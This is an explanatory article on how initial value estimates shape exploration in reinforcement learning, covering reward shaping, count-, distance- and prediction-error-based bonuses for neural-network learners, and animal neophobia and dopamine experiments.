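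The main task had two ends, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 1. Only one action led towards the 10, and one time in five it failed and sent the learner back. All the other actions led towards the 1 and almost always worked. Both pessimistic learners quickly found the reward of 1 and kept returning to it. They could escape only through a long run of lucky random choices, and they took longer to learn the best behaviour than the learner that always chose at random.

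Lim and DeJong describe the gain from optimistic values as exponential. They report the number of steps only as curves on logarithmic scales, without exact counts. The graph comparing all four learners, on tasks with up to 22 states, has a scale that runs to a billion steps. The graph for optimistic learners alone, on tasks with up to 40 states, has a scale that runs only to 10 million.

The other task is a counterexample. It had a single goal, worth 10, and no inferior goal for a learner to get stuck on. The learner with non-zero pessimistic values did better than the optimistic one, which needed more updates to bring its estimates down to the true values. The learner that started at zero did no better than random choice, especially in the larger versions of the task.

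The threshold from the first update explains why the two pessimistic learners differed so much. A small positive initial value may be well below the true value, but it still falls after a step with no reward, so the learner tries another action, whereas a value of exactly 0 cannot fall after such a step. The small positive value did harm only in the task with two ends, where the reward of 1 raised the estimates on the route to the worse end above those of the untried alternatives.

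### A charge on every step acts like a higher initial value

In Koenig and Simmons's task, changing the rewards had the same effect as changing the initial values. This is because subtracting c from every reward lowers every true value by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so unchanged initial values become higher relative to the true values by exactly that amount.

To see that the learner's behaviour also matches, compare two learners with the same experiences. Learner A receives the original rewards and starts every estimate K higher than learner B, where K = c/(1 − γ). Learner B receives the original rewards minus c. As long as A's estimates are all exactly K higher, the outcomes that they use for an update are:

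- for A, r + γM, where M is A's highest estimate in the next state
- for B, r − c + γ(M − K)

B's outcome is lower by c + γK, which equals K because c = (1 − γ)K. Both learners move their estimates the same fraction of the way toward their outcomes, so the difference between their estimates remains K after every update. Adding K to every estimate does not change which one is highest, so A and B make the same choices throughout.

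If c is 1 and γ is 0.9, K is 10, so taking one seed from a bird at every step makes it behave as if all its initial values were 10 seeds higher. If γ is 0.99, taking one seed per step is equivalent to raising them by 100. The equivalence fails when episodes can end early, because a learner that ends an episode avoids the remaining losses.

### Hints about particular states

A designer often knows something about which states are promising and wants to convey this to the learner with extra rewards. If these rewards are chosen carelessly, they can distract the learner from the real task. For example, a bird that earns a bonus each time it lands on the right hedge might hop on and off it repeatedly to collect the bonus.

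Potential-based shaping, a method from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every move. This rewards the learner for moving to a promising state and penalises it for moving back, so it cannot gain extra reward by going round in circles. Under standard conditions, the best behaviour for the shaped rewards is also best for the original ones.

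Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards behaves like one that receives none but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its initial estimate for every action in state s.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the designer gives the perch a potential of 2 and the hedge a potential of 5. Two birds fly from the perch to the hedge and find nothing there.

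| | Bird with shaping rewards | Bird with raised initial values |
|---|---|---|
| Initial value of flying to the hedge | 0 | 2 |
| Highest estimate at the hedge | 0 | 5 |
| Reward for the flight | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0 |
| Outcome used in the update | 2.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| New estimate | 1.25 | 3.25 |

Both estimates rise by 1.25, so they still differ by 2, the perch's potential. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners' estimates always change by the same amount. If the estimates have changed by the same amounts so far, the shaping reward exactly makes up for the missing potentials in the next update, so the estimates change by the same amount again.

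The two learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on differences between the estimates in a state, as greedy and epsilon-greedy choices do. All the actions at the perch get the same extra 2, so the potential of the perch does not affect what a bird does there. Bootstrapping passes that potential back to the estimates for actions that lead to the perch, which can affect the bird's choices in other states.

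A fixed penalty on every step is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the same potential K, each move earns γK − K, which is a penalty of (1 − γ)K. Wiewiora's theorem also shows what goes wrong when episodes end. The state in which an episode ends must have a potential of 0, because the learner makes no further move on which that potential could be subtracted. A fixed penalty in effect gives that state a potential of K too.

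*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because they require both learners to have the same sequence of experiences. This objection seems too strong for learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. Two such learners that have had the same experiences so far choose their next action with the same probabilities, so neither tends to have better experiences. The equivalence is less certain if the potentials change during learning or a neural network produces the estimates.

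Shaping can therefore help or hurt exploration for the same reasons an initial value can. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which the same initial value is pessimistic under the original rewards and optimistic under shaped ones. Under the original rewards, the learner has to complete the right path by luck, as in the combination lock. The shaped rewards reduce the number of attempts it needs, which then grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

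Even ideal reward shaping can fail if the initial values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko shaped the rewards of a Q-learner in a 25-by-25 grid with the best possible potential, the true value of each state. The reward was then exactly 0 for every best move and negative for every other move. The learner found the way quickly when its estimates started at 0, but with initial values of 1 or −1 it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. At 1, it has to try every action, possibly many times, before a good one stands out. At −1, the estimate of a poor move can rise on the first try, and the learner then repeats that move.

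They correct this by adding (1 − γ)Q − r to the reward for every move except one that ends an episode, where Q is the initial value and r is the ordinary reward per step. This moves the threshold to exactly the right place from the first update. In a further grid experiment with γ at 0.95 and an initial value of 1, the correction was 0.05 per step when ordinary moves had zero reward. For each initial value they tried, only the matching correction led the learner to the best route within 250,000 steps.

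The results were less reliable when each move had a reward of −1. With the matching correction, some runs succeeded quickly and others not at all. Because the state that ends an episode must keep a potential of 0, the last move gives an extra reward equal to the correction divided by 1 − γ. With an initial value of 0, the correction is 1 per step and the extra reward is 20. The learner receives this reward even if the episode ends because time ran out, so some runs kept returning to the state where that had happened.

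### Optimism without knowing the size of the rewards

All these calculations require the designer to know roughly how large the rewards are. An initial value of 10 is very optimistic in a game that gives 1 point at a time, but pessimistic in one that gives thousands.

*Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) lets the learner find the scale itself. The learner divides every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward it receives, then subtracts 1 − γ. By the rule for charges, subtracting 1 − γ from every reward is like raising every initial value by 1, so an initial value of 0 amounts to expecting one more reward as large as the first. The learner doesn't need to know the scale before that first reward arrives, because until then every reward is 0 and dividing changes nothing.

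An initial value of 0 is practical here because the learner computes each estimate as a weighted sum of features of the screen, and the number of active features varies. Setting all the weights to 0 makes every estimate 0, and no other simple setting gives the same estimate everywhere. To remove the incentive to end an episode early, the method deducts a lump sum at the end, equal to the discounted charges for the time remaining.

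They tested the method on two Atari games, averaging 30 runs for each setting. In *Freeway*, a chicken scores a point by crossing a busy road, which takes dozens of upward moves, and the learner has 18 actions to choose from at each step. The optimistic learner found the points sooner than the ordinary one at both learning rates they tried. In *Private Eye*, where the player must travel through many screens and avoid enemies, the optimistic learner was reckless and took much longer to recognise bad states. At the higher learning rate, however, it also found larger rewards than the ordinary learner ever did.

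The first reward can be a poor guide to the size of later ones. *Private Eye* gives 100 points for small successes along the way and far more at the end, so a scale based on an early 100 makes the learner only mildly optimistic about the final reward. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that their form of optimism is mild. They mention a stronger form that assumes a reward as large as the first at every step, which would multiply the initial value by 1/(1 − γ).

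### Curious and conservative deep learners

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the estimates, which usually start near 0. Changing the rewards is easier than setting all the estimates to some other value. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) changes the rewards to make deep learners bolder or more cautious. Subtracting a positive constant from every reward makes untried actions look better than those the network has learned about, and adding the constant instead makes them look worse.

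They tested caution in offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. Adding a constant to the rewards improved two existing methods in all their experiments, and subtracting a constant made them worse. Each result covers 10 runs.

Researchers trained three networks on the same experience from simulated walking robots, adding 0.5 to the rewards for one network, subtracting 0.5 for another and leaving the third's unchanged. If γ is 0.99, adding 0.5 is equivalent to lowering the initial values by 50, and subtracting 0.5 is equivalent to raising them by 50. Each time the learner updated its behaviour, it used one of the three networks at random. It did better than the standard method in all five environments. In most of them it also did better than a version with three unshifted networks, which suggests that the improvement didn't come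 only from having more networks and that the shifts helped too.

Most surprisingly, Sun and colleagues found that a deep Q-learner did worse in five exploration tasks when they added a bonus meant to encourage exploration. The bonus, called random network distillation (RND), is an extra reward that is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as they become familiar. At the start of learning, everything is unfamiliar, so every step earns the bonus. This raises the estimates for actions the learner has tried, while those for untried actions stay near 0. The bonus therefore acts at first like a pessimistic initial value, because the learner can collect the bonus for a new action only after taking it, and a greedy learner has no reason to do so.

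Subtracting a constant large enough to make the bonus negative everywhere solved the problem. Familiar actions are then penalized more than unfamiliar ones, and untried actions look best. The learner did better than the plain Q-learner with a constant of 1, and better still with 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the rewards without a novelty bonus also helped.

These experiments support the direction of the effect better than its explanation. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues leave out the condition on states where episodes end. In a task that ends at the goal, a penalty on every step also gives the learner a stronger reason to finish quickly, so optimism may not account for all of the improvement. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no theory of how large the shift should be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) nonetheless applies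 the technique to a deep Q-learner that explored too little while learning to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution.

Müller and Kudenko could calculate the matching correction for a table of estimates, but when they moved from grids to networks, they did not try to match it to the network's initial values. Training a network on some states can change its estimates for others, so a state's initial value may have changed before the learner first reaches it.

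## Do initial values survive in a neural network?

An optimistic initial value usually does not last long in a neural network. A table stores a separate estimate for every state-action pair, so an untried pair keeps its initial value. A network computes all its estimates from one shared set of weights, so correcting the estimate for a visited state also changes the estimates for other states, including those the learner has never seen.

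A formula with two weights can show this. Suppose a bird estimates the value of any feeder as b + w × brightness, with b starting at 10 and w at 0. The old feeder has a brightness of 1 and the new one a brightness of 2, so both estimates start at 10. The bird happens to try the old feeder first and gets 4 seeds, 6 fewer than expected. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's influence on the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, b falls to 9.4 and w to −0.6. The estimate is now 8.8 for the old feeder and 8.2 for the new one, so the bird goes back to the old feeder, and the gap widens with every visit. The estimates settle at 4 for the old feeder and 1 for the new one, even though the new one would have given 6 seeds. If the bird had kept a table with a separate value for each feeder, its estimate for the new one would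 still be 10.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) gives the general rule for small updates. The change in an unvisited pair's estimate is roughly the learning rate times the error on the visited pair times a measure of how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. In a table, this measure is zero for any two different pairs. Here it is 3 between the two feeders and 2 between the old feeder and itself, so the unvisited feeder's estimate falls 1.5 times as much as the visited one's.

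These side effects, known as churn, are large in practice. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single update changes the greedy action in about 10% of all states when a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, learns to play Atari games. Churn can help exploration, because a learner whose greedy action keeps changing tries many actions and can explore without random choices. But unlike an optimistic initial value in a table, churn does not specifically favour untried actions.

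In *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this loss of initial values on a simple curve-fitting task. They set the bias of the last layer, a constant added to the output, to 3 in ten networks, so that each network's outputs started around 3 everywhere. They then trained the networks on a few data points. The outputs moved away from 3 even where there were no data, and the curves there differed greatly between networks. A designer can therefore choose where a network's estimates start, but cannot predict whether an unvisited state will still look better than a visited one after training.

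The demonstration involves no rewards or actions, and it does not show how far from the data the initial value might survive. The reward shifts in the previous section depend on this, because Sun and colleagues assume that a network's output for very unfamiliar pairs stays near zero, where it started. This assumption may hold for pairs unlike anything in the training data, but a learner usually has to choose between actions in a state that closely resembles ones it knows.

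### Optimism outside the network

Rashid and colleagues' solution is to keep the optimism out of the network. Their method, Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning (OPIQ), lets the network start near zero as usual and adds a count-based bonus to its output:

adjusted estimate = network's estimate + C/(N + 1)^M

N is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state, C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how fast it fades. The table shows the bonus used to choose actions at the settings that worked best in two of their experiments.

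| Earlier tries (N) | Maze: C = 100, M = 2 | Chain: C = 1, M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.32 |

Suppose the bird's network estimates the value of the new feeder at 1 and the old one at 4, and the bird has visited the old feeder nine times. With the maze setting, the adjusted estimates are 101 and 5, so the bird tries the new feeder. With the chain setting, they are 2 and 4.32, so it stays at the old one. C has to be large enough relative to the rewards, just as an initial value does in a table.

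The learner uses the adjusted estimates both to choose actions and to bootstrap, so the bonus also spreads back to actions that lead to states with untried actions, as an optimistic initial value does in a table.

A very large M makes the bonus equal to C before the first try and almost zero afterwards, which is how the initial value works in UCB-H. Rashid and colleagues prove that a table version of OPIQ, with estimates starting at 0, has the same regret guarantee as UCB-H when M is at least 1. For smaller M, the guarantee has an extra term that grows as T^(1 − M), where T is the number of steps. The proof does not cover neural networks. For those, Rashid and colleagues prefer a moderate M because one training update can't completely replace an old estimate. On the chain, a learner with M = 0.1 spent too much time on pairs it already knew, and a very large M also slowed exploration.

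### Three tests of OPIQ

The chain is a row of 100 states. The learner starts in the second state and has 109 steps per attempt. Moving left at the left end earns 0.001, and moving right at the right end earns 1. The learner needs 99 correct moves to earn the larger reward, which leaves ten steps to spare. Each state has two actions, and the one that moves the learner right differs from state to state. Rashid and colleagues trained each learner for 100,000 steps and compared medians over 20 runs.

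OPIQ did best. A DQN that received count-based bonuses only as extra rewards could not find the larger reward reliably, but it did much better when its output bias started at 1. An optimistic start can therefore last long enough in a network to be useful. Machado and colleagues had subtracted a constant from every reward with simpler learners, but here that method failed at every setting, and the networks trained with it soon settled on the 0.001 reward on the left.

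Rashid and colleagues don't explain why one form of optimism helped and the other failed. The amount of optimism may partly explain the difference. Their discount factor was 0.99, so even the smallest constant they subtracted, 0.1, corresponds to raising the initial values by 10 in a table. The best output bias was 1, and they also tried 10.

The second test was a maze that the learner saw as a picture of 24 by 24 pixels. The learner had four actions, whose effects again differed from place to place, and 250 steps to reach a goal worth 10. With a million training steps and eight runs per method, OPIQ found the goal and none of the competing methods did. Raising the output bias had worked on the chain, but it had very little effect on how much of the maze a learner with count-based rewards explored. Subtracting a constant from the rewards also had very little effect.

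OPIQ found the goal even when it used the bonus only for choosing actions. This version otherwise matched the DQN with count-based rewards, which did not find the goal. Its rewards were less stable without the bonus in bootstrapping. Removing the ordinary count-based rewards from OPIQ also hurt performance, which surprised Rashid and colleagues because the maze has no randomness for those rewards to guard against. They suspect that the extra rewards make the learning problem easier.

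DORA, another competitor that failed, trains a second network to act as a counter. The network's output starts high and is supposed to fall only as the learner revisits a state-action pair. In the maze, the output soon fell almost everywhere, and the learner lost its incentive to explore. The counter had lost its initial values in the same way as a network of value estimates does.

The third test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many trap-filled rooms and very few rewards. OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time. Over four runs, its median room count and median score were both well above those of the other methods.

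Twelve rooms was not a record, because *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) had already reported 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level after the same number of game frames, with count-based rewards alone. The two results are not directly comparable, because Rashid and colleagues used a less predictable version of the game in which the previous action repeats at random a quarter of the time. The underlying learner also affects scores. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) retested several bonuses on this game with a stronger learner, and each scored higher than in the original work, mostly because of that learner. The comparison within Rashid and colleagues' experiment is fairer, though four runs is a small number.

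Other tests of reward subtraction have had mixed results. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, a deep learner using Machado and colleagues' method did better than an ordinary one in *Freeway*, but no better in the other four hard Atari games. Sun and colleagues found that subtraction helped a DQN in all five of their exploration tasks. These results suggest that shifting the initial values can help a network in some tasks, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

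### Distance to the nearest visited point

Counting is awkward when states vary continuously. A robot is almost never in exactly the same position twice, so an exact count would stay at zero forever. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, use distance instead. Their method, DOIE, treats a state and an action together as a point, finds the nearest point the learner has visited and calculates how well known the new point is:

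knownness = 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²)

Here d is the distance to the nearest visited point, and d₀ is a length scale that the designer chooses. The adjusted estimate is a weighted average of the network's estimate and an upper limit on the value, with the knownness as the weight on the network's estimate.

If the network's estimate is 4 and the upper limit is 10, the adjusted estimate is 4 at a visited point, 7 at a distance of d₀ and 9.4 at three times that distance. Far from the learner's experience, the network's output has little effect on the adjusted estimate. DOIE therefore comes closer to what a table does than OPIQ, which adds its bonus to whatever the network outputs there.

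Lobel and colleagues tested DOIE in a maze with continuous positions, where each attempt lasts 50 steps and the best route takes about 25. In five runs of 2,000 attempts each, only DOIE and OMEGA, a method that generates goals for the learner to practise, reached the exit. DOIE got there nearly 300 attempts sooner. OPIQ failed even after extensive tuning, and so did a learner with a raised output bias.

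They also used four simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot stand up, and changed them so that every attempt began far from the reward. Over eight runs, DOIE learned fastest early on in three tasks and came second to the novelty bonus RND in the fourth. These tasks have at most 19 dimensions, and the distances between points have a physical meaning, whereas distances between camera images are much less informative.

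A further experiment suggests that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping rewards and raised initial values can fail when values are not stored in a table. Lobel and colleagues tested each approach on a task in which a weak car must first drive away from its goal to gain momentum. Lowering DOIE's upper limit for states far from the goal helped the learner find the goal faster, and deliberately misleading limits delayed the learner but did not stop it from finding the goal. With shaping rewards that gave roughly the same information, the learner reached the goal in only 3 of 10 runs. In the other runs, it kept pushing straight towards the goal for the immediate reward.

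### Value bonuses from prediction errors

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) presents VBE, a method that computes a bonus without counts or distances. VBE trains one network, the predictor, to match the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The predictor's error should be small for familiar state-action pairs and large for unfamiliar ones. When the learner chooses an action, it adds this error, multiplied by a bonus scale, to its value estimate. With several fixed networks, each with its own predictor, it uses the largest error.

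Because the error exists before the learner has tried an action, it can encourage a first visit, unlike a bonus paid as a reward.

The predictor learns by bootstrapping from an artificial reward rather than by copying the fixed network directly. This reward is the fixed network's output for the present action minus γ times its output for the next one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the outputs for the three actions of a short attempt are 3, 5 and 2. The artificial rewards are 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, then 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, then 2. Their discounted total is −1.5 + 2.88 + 1.62 = 3, the fixed network's output for the first action. The later outputs cancel whatever their values, so the predictor has a correct answer to learn, and its error can in principle fall to zero. Bootstrapping also makes the error for one action depend on the errors in the next state, so a familiar action that leads somewhere unfamiliar can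 keep a high bonus.

Wahab and colleagues prove that, if the bonus scale is large enough, any given pair starts with an adjusted estimate above a chosen maximum with high probability. The proof assumes that the last layer's weights come from a normal distribution and that its inputs are scaled to a standard length. It also requires several predictors, with at least six needed for a probability of 90%.

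This guarantee holds only before training begins. The predictors are networks too, so training them on visited pairs could also reduce their errors on unvisited ones, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. There is also no proof that the bonuses eventually disappear, though they did in all of Wahab and colleagues' experiments.

The most striking result comes from DeepSea, a triangular grid in which the learner moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. A grid with 50 rows has 1,275 states. VBE visited all of them within 10,000 attempts, while learners with two kinds of reward bonus, RND and ACB, largely stopped finding new states after about 300. But every state had its own separate input, so the learner was in effect using a table and did not have to generalise. The result is good evidence that a bonus before the first visit matters, but it doesn't show much about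 whether the bonus survives in a network.

In the more relevant tests, which used real networks, VBE learned fastest and finished best in all four classic exploration tasks, with 5 runs for DeepSea and 30 for each of the others. In one task, a simulated fish can drift downstream to a small reward or swim against the current to a large one. Wahab and colleagues reversed the numbering of positions because randomly initialised networks tended to give higher values to higher inputs, which favoured swimming upstream under the original numbering. The initial values of an ordinary network therefore differ from state to state, and a learner can score well on a benchmark because their pattern happens to suit the task.

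VBE had mixed results on six Atari games, with three runs of 25 million steps each. It beat Bootstrapped DQN, a well-known method that keeps several value networks, in every game. RND was slightly better than VBE in *Pitfall*, ACB overtook VBE late in *Gravitar*, and no method did well in *Private Eye*.

### What the repairs cost

With a table, the learner needs no separate record of what it has tried, because an untried entry keeps its initial value. A neural network requires some other way to identify what is new.

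| Method | Sign that a pair is new | What the designer must choose | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPIQ (Rashid and colleagues) | Low count | How to group similar states; size and fading of the bonus | Storing and looking up counts |
| DOIE (Lobel and colleagues) | Distance from visited points | Distance measure, length scale, upper limit on value | Comparing each new point with stored ones |
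| VBE (Wahab and colleagues) | Large prediction error | Number of predictors, bonus scale | About twice the computation per step |

How states are grouped affects which ones the learner treats as new. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Rashid and colleagues shrank each picture to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey and counted how often each reduced picture appeared. If the groups are too broad, the learner treats new states as familiar. For example, a bird that counts all wooden feeders together would, after nine visits to one, give a new one a bonus of 1 instead of 100. If the groups are too narrow, almost every state counts as new and the learner loses the benefit of generalisation, which is the reason for using a network.

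DOIE has a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. To avoid comparing each point with the learner's entire history, it stores a visited point only if no stored point is close. Wider spacing between stored points makes it faster but leaves more gaps in its exploration. In the continuous maze, a DOIE run took 2 hours 45 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for RND.

Network-based measures of novelty can also underestimate uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, tested two common ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. One compares ten separately trained networks, and the other adds fixed random networks to the trained ones. Both underestimated uncertainty in these gaps on a curve-fitting task. The second method is related to VBE's fixed networks, so VBE's errors might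 also shrink too early in such gaps, though the experiment did not include VBE.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace the fixed random networks with random wave-like functions that have a chosen length scale, so uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Their full method, DEVOTE, explores better than strong competitors, but it is much more complicated than setting high initial values in a table. One network learns to cancel the random function at visited pairs, and what remains marks a pair as new. Another network passes this signal back from later states, and the learner keeps separate policies for exploring and for earning reward. The exploring parts also need regular partial resets to fresh random weights. Without resets, a growing share of units became inactive in a test maze, and exploration eventually stalled.

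Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, puts the initial values into the training data. The learner trains on randomly weighted real and invented experiences, then follows the resulting estimates for a whole attempt before drawing new weights. The invented experiences lose influence overall as real ones accumulate, but they remain the only data for states the learner has never visited. This method solved DeepSea with up to 50 rows using a single value network. However, the designer has to decide which experiences to invent and how rewarding to make them.

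## Is neophobia a pessimistic initial value?

Animals can show neophobia, which is avoidance of new objects, foods or places. Rats avoid unfamiliar foods, for example, and *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann, Daw and colleagues, 2008) attributes this to the risk of serious illness. A neophobic animal may still approach something new at first. A mouse that meets a strange object often walks up to it, retreats quickly and comes back. *Multiple Dopamine Systems* (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019) reports that this often goes on for more than ten minutes. Some mice then settle near the object, while others avoid it.

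If neophobia is a pessimistic initial value, an animal predicts harm from new things by default, and so undervalues them until experience lowers the prediction. Suppose a bird correctly expects 6 seeds from the new feeder, but also expects a risk of harm that it would give up 4 seeds to avoid. Its initial value for the new feeder is then 2. The old feeder is worth 4, so a greedy bird stays there.

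Experiments on mice support part of this comparison. Mice behave as if they expect a new object to be harmful by default, and one group of dopamine neurons helps to keep them cautious. But they approach the object before they avoid it, which a simple low initial value can't explain. The default expectation may also depend more on how striking the object is than on how new it is.

### Novelty as a sign of reward

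The comparison came from research on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward does not arrive. Their activity therefore resembles the gap between outcome and estimate in the update rule. Neuroscientists call this gap a prediction error.

Some of these neurons also respond to new sights and sounds that predict no reward. In one experiment, an unfamiliar tone made a dopamine neuron in a cat fire rapidly and then more slowly than normal, and the response lasted for many repetitions. Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, offered two possible explanations, both of which treat novelty as a reason to explore. The first is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for meeting something new, which shrinks as the thing becomes familiar. The second is a shaping bonus, a provisional prediction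 of reward that attaches to a new stimulus and guides early behaviour until learning replaces it.

A novelty bonus that shrinks too slowly can distract an animal from real rewards, because new things become worth seeking for their own sake. A shaping bonus avoids this by cancelling itself out, as in potential-based shaping. Suppose it adds 1 to the predicted reward for as long as a new tone lasts. When the tone begins, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, which is a prediction error of +1. When the tone ends without a reward, the prediction drops back to 0, which is an error of −1, so the errors add up to zero. Over many repetitions the animal learns a correction of −1, and its total prediction for the tone becomes 0. Kakade and Dayan point out that a fixed shaping bonus is equivalent to a higher initial value, which Wiewiora proved a year later.

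The cat's neuron showed the rise and fall that a shaping bonus implies. A novelty bonus can produce the same pattern, but only after some learning, so a fall the first time the animal hears the tone would point to a shaping bonus. The recording doesn't show the early repetitions clearly enough to tell. Kakade and Dayan also left open what dopamine does in punishment and aversion, which they considered the main conflict between their theory and the data.

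Wittmann and colleagues looked for the same kind of bonus in people's choices. On each trial, a person in a brain scanner saw four landscape photographs, picked one and won either £1 or nothing. Each picture had a fixed probability of paying, about one in three on average, and stayed for about 20 trials before another replaced it. Before the game, the researchers had shown everyone half the pictures eight times each, without rewards. The new pictures therefore paid as well on average as the familiar ones, and people knew equally little about how well either kind paid.

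The researchers fitted the update rule to the choices of 15 people, with one initial value for new pictures and another for familiar ones. The initial values averaged £0.41 for new pictures and £0.37 for familiar ones. This 4p bonus for novelty was small but statistically significant, and the model with two initial values fitted better than a model with one. Across individuals, the initial value for new pictures ranged from 17% lower than for familiar ones to 53% higher. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to reward, followed the extra prediction errors that the bonus implied, and this activity was stronger in people with larger bonuses.

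This evidence directly supports treating novelty as a change in initial value, though it comes from a safe setting where the worst outcome was winning nothing. Wittmann and colleagues expected that researchers could extend the approach to fear, where novelty might lower the initial value instead.

### Novelty as a sign of danger

Recordings from mice suggest that the brain has a separate system for this. The striatum is the main area that receives dopamine, and different groups of dopamine neurons supply different parts of it. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) reports optical-fibre recordings from the ends of these neurons while mice learned what various odours predicted. In the ventral striatum, a new odour produced no response until the mice had experienced it with water. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, a new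 odour produced a strong response the first time it was presented, and the response faded over later trials at a rate that depended on what the odour predicted.

In these mice, the signal in the ventral striatum started out neutral, which counts against the idea that the reward system gives anything new a high initial value. Wittmann and colleagues found a novelty signal there in people, but perhaps only because their participants had already learned that pictures in the game paid money. An untrained mouse has no reason to expect water from a smell. Their study also used brain scans, which can't identify the neurons that produce a signal.

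The response in the tail of the striatum looks more like a prediction of danger. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida report in their review of this work that the dopamine neurons supplying the tail also respond to air puffs and loud sounds, but not to a bitter taste or a missing reward. When researchers stimulated these neurons as mice collected water on one side of a box, the mice chose that side less often. Mice without these neurons stopped avoiding a side where they received air puffs, but still learned to avoid one that gave bitter or smaller drinks. The neurons therefore seem to help mice learn to avoid external threats in particular.

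Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, destroyed these neurons in mice with a toxin to test the effect on neophobia. When given a new object, the treated mice at first made short, cautious visits, as normal mice do. Within minutes, however, they lost their caution and stayed much longer on each visit, though they approached no more often. In another test, the researchers stimulated the neurons in mice that were near a familiar object. These mice went back to short visits and quick retreats, and kept doing so after the stimulation ended.

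Both results suggest that the neurons provide a learning signal that makes the mouse more cautious on later visits. If they only triggered retreat, destroying them should have changed the first visit, and the effect of stimulation should have ended when the stimulation did. *Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* reports that activating brainstem cells that inhibit dopamine neurons made mice engage more with a new object and retreat less. This agrees with the other two results, but it is weaker evidence about threat because the same treatment also delayed and slowed actions that led to reward.

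### Twenty-six mice and a new object

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) make the most detailed case for a default prediction of harm. They let each mouse explore an empty arena, 60 cm square, for 25 minutes a day for two days. They then taped an object, usually a set of Lego blocks, to the floor near one corner and returned the mouse for 25 minutes a day on at least four more days. Software tracked the mouse's nose, ears and the base of its tail. A visit began when the nose or tail came within 7 cm of the object's centre.

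All 26 mice in the main analysis approached the object within the first ten minutes, and all did so cautiously, facing it with their tails behind them. After several of these visits, some mice relaxed and let their tails come closer to the object than their noses, which Akiti and colleagues took as a sign of engagement. Other mice never did this in any session.

These differences between mice were stable. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated with the time it spent there on the second day (0.87) and the fourth (0.66). It did not correlate significantly with the time the mouse had spent in the same corner before the object was there, so the mice differed in how they responded to the object, not merely in how much they liked the corner.

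A new object in a familiar arena is both new and unexpected. To separate the two, Akiti and colleagues put the test object in the home cages of nine mice for half an hour a day over several days before the test. Nine other mice had a different object in their cages, so the test object was new to them. In the arena, both groups began with cautious visits, but the mice that knew the object soon let their tails come close to it and spent more time near it than the others did. So an unexpected object is enough to cause a cautious first inspection, and novelty also delays or prevents engagement. This fits the comparison with initial values, since the mice that knew the object had already had a chance to learn that it was harmless.

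Akiti and colleagues then repeated the toxin experiment with 17 treated mice and 17 that had the same surgery without the toxin. Every mouse began with cautious visits, but the treated mice moved on to engagement more often and spent more time near the object. They didn't make significantly fewer visits with their tails behind them. In a finer analysis of the mice's movements, however, the researchers identified a characteristic cautious approach and a characteristic cautious retreat, and the treated mice used both less often. In the untreated mice, the cautious retreat followed the cautious approach 71% of the time, which suggests that a mouse decides how it will retreat before it reaches the object.

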